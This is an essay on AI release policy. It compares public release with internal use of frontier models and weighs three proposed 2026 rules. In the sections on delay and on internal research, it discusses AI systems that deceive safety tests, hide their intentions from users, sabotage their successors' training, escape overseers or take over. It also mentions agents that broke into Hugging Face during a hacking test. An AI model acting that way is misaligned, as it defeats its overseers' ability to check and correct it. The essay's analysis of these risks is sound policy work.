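OpenAI monitored public forums and found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but no direct misuse. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and the company attributed much of it to press coverage of the first announcement. It acknowledged that it could not see what skilled groups, such as those working for governments, were doing. The delay may have prevented harm, or GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous. The second explanation is at least as likely, because no known disaster followed the final release either.

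OpenAI also had only partial control over the timing. According to Solaiman and colleagues, a student at the Technical University of Munich and a group at Brown University independently replicated GPT-2 during the nine months. The Munich student decided not to publish, but the Brown group released a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. Frontier models are now too expensive for students to replicate, but rival companies still can.

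OpenAI announced the largest GPT-2 model at the start, so for the nine months before its release the public knew about it but could not use it. When a developer keeps a model secret, the public also does not know that it exists.

With GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI began offering customers its main models over the internet without giving them the weights, which let it watch for abuse and withdraw access. OpenAI came to call its approach of releasing a succession of new models "iterative deployment". In a February 2023 essay about planning for artificial general intelligence, Sam Altman argued that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand AI and lawmakers time to regulate it. He also warned that OpenAI might change course if release came to do more harm than good.

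In the late-2026 debate over whether to stop releasing frontier models, some people Mills spoke to favored a compromise in which companies would keep their strongest models internal and sell products built on them, for example in science and mathematics. Customers would benefit from the models' work but could not try the models on tasks the developer had not thought of, which is how users discover many surprises.

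### Adaptation buffers

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability that has spread to a given extent. They divide measures into those that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. Against voice-cloning fraud, for instance, prison sentences might deter offenders, banks could call customers back before moving their money, and insurance could repay victims. They recommend adaptation because restricting who can build or obtain advanced AI gets harder as more developers appear, and also blocks good uses along with bad ones.

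A bank will not start calling customers back to verify requests until it knows that AI can imitate them. The first company to reach a capability spends a great deal on it, and the cost then falls until almost anyone can have it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer" and thinks governments should use it to prepare, since trying to stop the capability from ever spreading is less realistic and more authoritarian.

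Secrecy uses up the buffer. If a capability becomes widely available *B* months after it first exists, and the developer hides it for the first *s* months, the public has

*B* − *s*

months to prepare. With a buffer of 12 months and a secret lasting four, eight are left. Shorter buffers make the same secrecy more costly, because four hidden months out of six leave only two.

Release can also shorten the buffer, since competitors can train their own models on a public model's answers. Suppose this brings wide availability forward by two months. A developer that released the model immediately would leave ten months to prepare, while one that immediately announced it but withheld it would leave the full 12. But release lets people practice, so a bank that tests its staff with real imitations will probably prepare better in ten months than one that only reads about them for 12.

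A developer can also combine the two approaches. If a model is able to hack, its developer might announce this at once, give the model to people who repair software, and let everyone else use it later. Anthropic did roughly the first two with Mythos Preview.

### Who learns from a restricted release

Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview through a program called Project Glasswing, and their work made many people outside the program safer. Someone who updates a web browser benefits from a repair even if they have never heard of the model that found the flaw.

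But the partners were looking for software flaws. They had little reason to ask the model for medical advice or test how much of a paralegal's job it could do, and schools and trade unions that wanted to find out had no access to it. Restricted release works best for dangers the developer has already identified, because it then knows whom to invite. It is much less likely to reveal a danger that nobody expected. AI Futures Project guesses that limited access loses most of the benefits of full release, which does more to show what a model can do and to make the public aware of it.

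Many people who defend computer systems are left out too. In June, while US export controls limited access to Anthropic's Mythos-class models, security leaders asked the government to lift the controls, saying they put defenders at a disadvantage, as reported in iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. A hospital's security team can't practice against a model it can't use, while a criminal who obtains a similar one can use it without anyone's permission. Widening access is difficult because a developer can check a few dozen large partners but can't easily tell thousands of small security firms from criminals posing as them.

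The choice of early-access partners also affects what the public eventually hears. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral third party decide who gets early access. This would bring in a wider range of users and reassure auditors that they would not lose access for publishing unflattering results.

Such a body would have had a case to consider in September 2026. Anthropic reportedly did not give AISI, the British government's testing institute, access to Mythos 5.1 (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). It was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Five weeks earlier, AISI had published its account of what Mythos 5 did to real people and organizations during a test. The timing does not show that the publication led to the loss of access, but other testers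 could reasonably wonder whether it did.

### Misuse in the near, medium and long term

*Beware delaying public deployment*, the essay in which AI Futures Project counted Mythos Preview's months of internal use, makes the most detailed case against delaying release. It starts with a scenario in which a company uses a model internally to help build a more capable one, then releases the stronger model, which takes over if it wants to and can. Because the catastrophe happens after the public release, it seems natural to put the safety checks at that point.

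The essay argues that this is too late, because the model doing the internal research has already shaped its successor's goals. By the time the successor is ready for release, it may be able to pass the safety tests by pretending to be safe. It may also escape or outmaneuver the people trying to stop its release. Even if it does none of these things, its developer will be under pressure to sell it because it is so useful. Delaying release therefore does little to prevent a takeover and leaves the public less able to understand what is happening.

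Unlike an AI seeking power, a malicious person often needs a model to be public before they can misuse it. The essay accepts that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the near term (weeks to months) if a model has a real chance of helping someone cause a catastrophe, but its view was that Mythos-level models had not reached that point.

According to the essay, the medium-term effect of delaying release is unclear. Delay keeps a dangerous tool from attackers, but also from a wide range of defenders, and it gives everyone less experience of how people misuse such models. The effect may differ between fields. Attackers probably have a bigger advantage over defenders with biological weapons than in hacking, but a company can also make its model refuse dangerous biology questions without hurting defenders much. Refusing hacking questions would hurt them more, because a security team testing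 its own network needs much the same help as an attacker.

The essay argues that delay is likely to increase misuse in the long term. The worst weapons may be ones that a future superintelligence invents, and nobody can prepare a specific defense against those yet. A society's safety would then depend on how well it had handled the arrival of advanced AI in general, and practice with earlier models should help it do this better.

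This last step is the weakest, because the benefit is vague and distant while the near-term danger is specific. Someone killed in an attack next year would gain nothing from society's greater experience in 2030. The essay acknowledges this and calls its conclusions tentative. It also describes a strategy in which public models never advance the frontier and defenders always have much stronger models, which might limit misuse better than gradual release. Companies would have to give up a great deal of revenue to maintain this strategy. If one of them eventually released its best model anyway, the public would face the large jump in capability that gradual release avoids.

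### Competition, recall and habit

AI Futures Project guesses that the benefits of public release outweigh the help it gives to rival developers. Secrecy may also encourage racing, since companies that can't see a rival's best model have to guess how far behind they are. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* similarly proposes openness about internal models because each company fears that another will automate AI research first and pull far ahead. Developers could describe their internal models without releasing them, but users could not then check the descriptions.

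Nobody can withdraw a model once its weights have spread. Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages in 2022, starting with a version that people could use only on the company's servers. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days later. Research into a system's effects on society usually takes weeks or months, and sometimes years, so the leak ended the first stage before anyone could have learned much from it.

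A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers. The US government's action against Claude Fable 5 showed this in the summer of 2026. Moon (2026) reports in *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* that Anthropic suspended access and restored it from July 1, once the government agreed. Public release was therefore reversible in practice, at least as long as nobody had stolen the weights.

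The shutdown may also have made companies less willing to release models. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) concludes that American developers now know the government can suspend their main products with little warning. A company that uses a model only internally has no customers to lose if that happens. Lawfare criticizes the government's process as arbitrary and says its focus on release misses serious dangers that may come from internal use.

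Withdrawing a model also cannot erase what other developers have learned to do. Mcmurchie (2026), in *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, expects today's safeguards to become trivial to break within several years and someone to publish open-weight models as capable as Fable 5.2. People can replace insecure software by then, but not the human body, so instructions for a biological weapon would be as deadly as before. This is a strong argument against releasing weights but a weaker one against hosted release. Comparable models will probably appear even if the original stays private, and the public would then encounter their capabilities for the first time, unprepared.

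Preventing the copies altogether would require controls on every developer. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* compares this with the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which has taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. That effort was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make and hide. AI training needs large numbers of chips, but the trained weights are a file, which is easier to hide than uranium.

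People may also get so used to steady improvement that they never become alarmed. This is a problem for anyone who hopes release will produce warning shots, because a society that adapts smoothly to each model may never decide to stop. Legislators might gradually come to accept a model that would have horrified them if it had arrived all at once.

Supporters of gradual release can reply that a shock big enough to change policy may also be big enough to kill people. The adjustments people make along the way are also useful in themselves. A bank that calls its customers back has reduced the danger whether or not Congress passes a law. A series of small incidents can also build support for a law, as the Senate's slow response to the Hugging Face attack suggests. Still, gradual release is better suited to dangers that people can handle through many separate adjustments than to a danger that requires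 a collective decision to stop.

### Three rules proposed in late 2026

In November 2026, Amodei proposed a law that would make developers wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei wants to prevent AI from building its own successors, one after another, without people understanding or controlling the process.

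The wait would give a developer's staff time to examine the model, but it would not require them to show it to anyone outside the company. Patel, whose essay calls for Anthropic and OpenAI to release their internal models, therefore suggested an amendment. A developer could use a model to build its successor only after the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. Patel expects this to help developers find alignment problems, alert the public and governments, prevent the leading company from gaining too much power, and weaken the race between companies.

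Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public*, published a week before Amodei's essay, proposed the simpler rule that developers may use only publicly released models for internal research. Brinton does not think the rule would slow AI enough on its own, but likes that it is clear, would not cut off the companies' revenue and would let the United States keep its lead over China.

| | Amodei's wait | Patel's amendment | Brinton's rule |
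|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest use in AI research | 60 to 90 days after training | 90 days after public release | The day of public release |
| Does the public get the model first? | Not necessarily | Yes, for 90 days | At the same time or earlier |
| A model the company never releases | Allowed in research after the wait | Not allowed to help build a successor | Not allowed in research |
| Incentive to release quickly | None | Strong | Strong |

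If the unreleased Model 2 counted as significantly more capable, Amodei's rule would have delayed Anthropic's internal work with it and then allowed that work. The other two rules would have required Anthropic to release Model 2 or stop using it to develop other models.

A longer wait than Anthropic's voluntary 14 days would also slow AI progress only modestly. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These estimates are generous because they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, whereas Amodei would apply it only to significantly more capable models. Gould and Bostock found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days. Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce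 the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that the wait would not provide that much time.

The public could gain more than those few months under Patel's amendment, because it would also see each model before the developer used it to build another. At present, outsiders learn of such a model after staff have used it for research, if at all. Because the 90 days begin at release, the amendment would also give a company in a hurry to use its model for research a reason to publish it sooner. That could put more pressure on testers who already have too little time.

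Ninety days is long enough to reveal some faults, such as GPT-4o's flattery, but perhaps not the harm they do to vulnerable people. Weapons research begun with a public model might also take longer than 90 days to produce anything visible.

Each rule would need precise definitions. A company could avoid Amodei's wait by training ten slightly better models in a row and arguing that none was significantly more capable than the last. It could meet the other two rules by offering a model at a price hardly anyone would pay. Lawmakers would have to measure progress against the last model that had been through the process, and set a minimum level of public access. Inspectors would also need to know which models a company was running.

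None of the three rules would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because the agents were taking a hacking test, not building a successor. Amodei's wider plan would help more in such a case because it would require companies to disclose serious incidents publicly.

### Is a model too risky for the public too risky for research?

Patel defends the amendment by arguing that if a company does not trust its safeguards to stop a customer from making a biological weapon, it should not trust them to stop a group of AI agents from corrupting the next model's training. Patel claims that the problems a company must solve before public release are a subset of those it must solve before letting a model build its successor.

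The main worry with public release is that a malicious person will use an obedient model, while the main worry with internal research is that a model will disobey the well-meaning people it works for. A model that followed anyone's instructions and could explain how to make viruses would be terrible to release, but a small, carefully chosen staff could use it fairly safely. A model with hidden goals might do little harm to the public, since customers can't let it alter its successor's training data, but might be very dangerous inside the company.

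The monitors differ too. A filter for biological weapons detects recognizable subjects, such as how to grow a particular virus, while a monitor for sabotage has to detect one deliberately wrong line among thousands in an ordinary program. A company might have a poor filter and a good sabotage monitor, but failure at the apparently easier job should reduce confidence that it has managed the harder one.

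Patel's argument is stronger if it compares how much damage release and research could each cause. Suppose releasing a model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster that does 1 unit of damage, and using it for research has a 0.1% chance of causing one that does 100 units. The expected damage is 0.02 units from release and 0.1 from research, so research is five times as dangerous even though it is 20 times less likely to cause a disaster. These numbers are invented, but anyone who thinks a corrupted successor could end human control of AI will rate the possible damage from research as very high. That person can agree with Patel's conclusion without accepting the claim about subsets.

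A company could answer that it protects its research in other ways, such as vetting its staff and limiting what the model can access. That answer was not very convincing in 2026, because developers often left safeguards off their internal models, as Gioino reported. As a result, the models that could do the most damage sometimes had the fewest safeguards.

The same difference makes public use a poor test of how a model will behave in research. Patel would let companies add filters to the public version and even train it to refuse advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use it for such work. In Patel's example, Anthropic could use Mythos for research once Fable had been available to the public. Customers might then spend 90 days with a version that refuses to do advanced AI research, and their use would not show whether the internal version would sabotage that research.

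AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, found most of Patel's essay very convincing but doubted that a trouble-free public period would provide much evidence of safety in research. A small calculation shows what that evidence depends on. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model would sabotage research. A safe model has a 99% chance of getting through 90 days of public use without visible trouble, and a saboteur has a 95% chance, because it has little to gain from misbehaving with customers. After 90 quiet days, the chance that the model is a saboteur is

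(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 9.6%.

The company would have learned almost nothing from three months of public use. If half of all saboteurs gave themselves away in public, the figure would fall to about 5.3%, which is a real improvement but still worryingly high. The result therefore depends on whether a model that would sabotage research would also misbehave in ordinary use. A careless model probably would, as the models in the 2026 incidents did in tests, but one that was patiently hiding its intentions probably would not.

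Public use also makes up a shrinking share of these models' use. AdamYedidia quotes Patel, who cites a leaked investors' letter estimating that Anthropic's own staff and systems account for about a third of all use of Claude. In the first half of 2026, their share was below 10%.

Release could still provide a warning even if it provides little reassurance. If a model surprises the mathematicians, programmers and legislators who try it, they learn how far AI has come before the developer uses the model to go further. They can learn this without knowing whether the model would sabotage research. AdamYedidia would prefer to stop frontier development altogether, but considers Patel's amendment a big improvement on Amodei's plan.

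Someone would still have to watch the model do research. During the 90 days, a developer could give vetted outside researchers monitored access to the internal version, without the refusals, and let them test it on the tasks it would later do for the company. Kokotajlo's 2025 proposal to admit at least ten thousand outside researchers would come close to this. These researchers would see behavior that customers can't, and with so many of them, a company couldn't easily keep an alarming result quiet.
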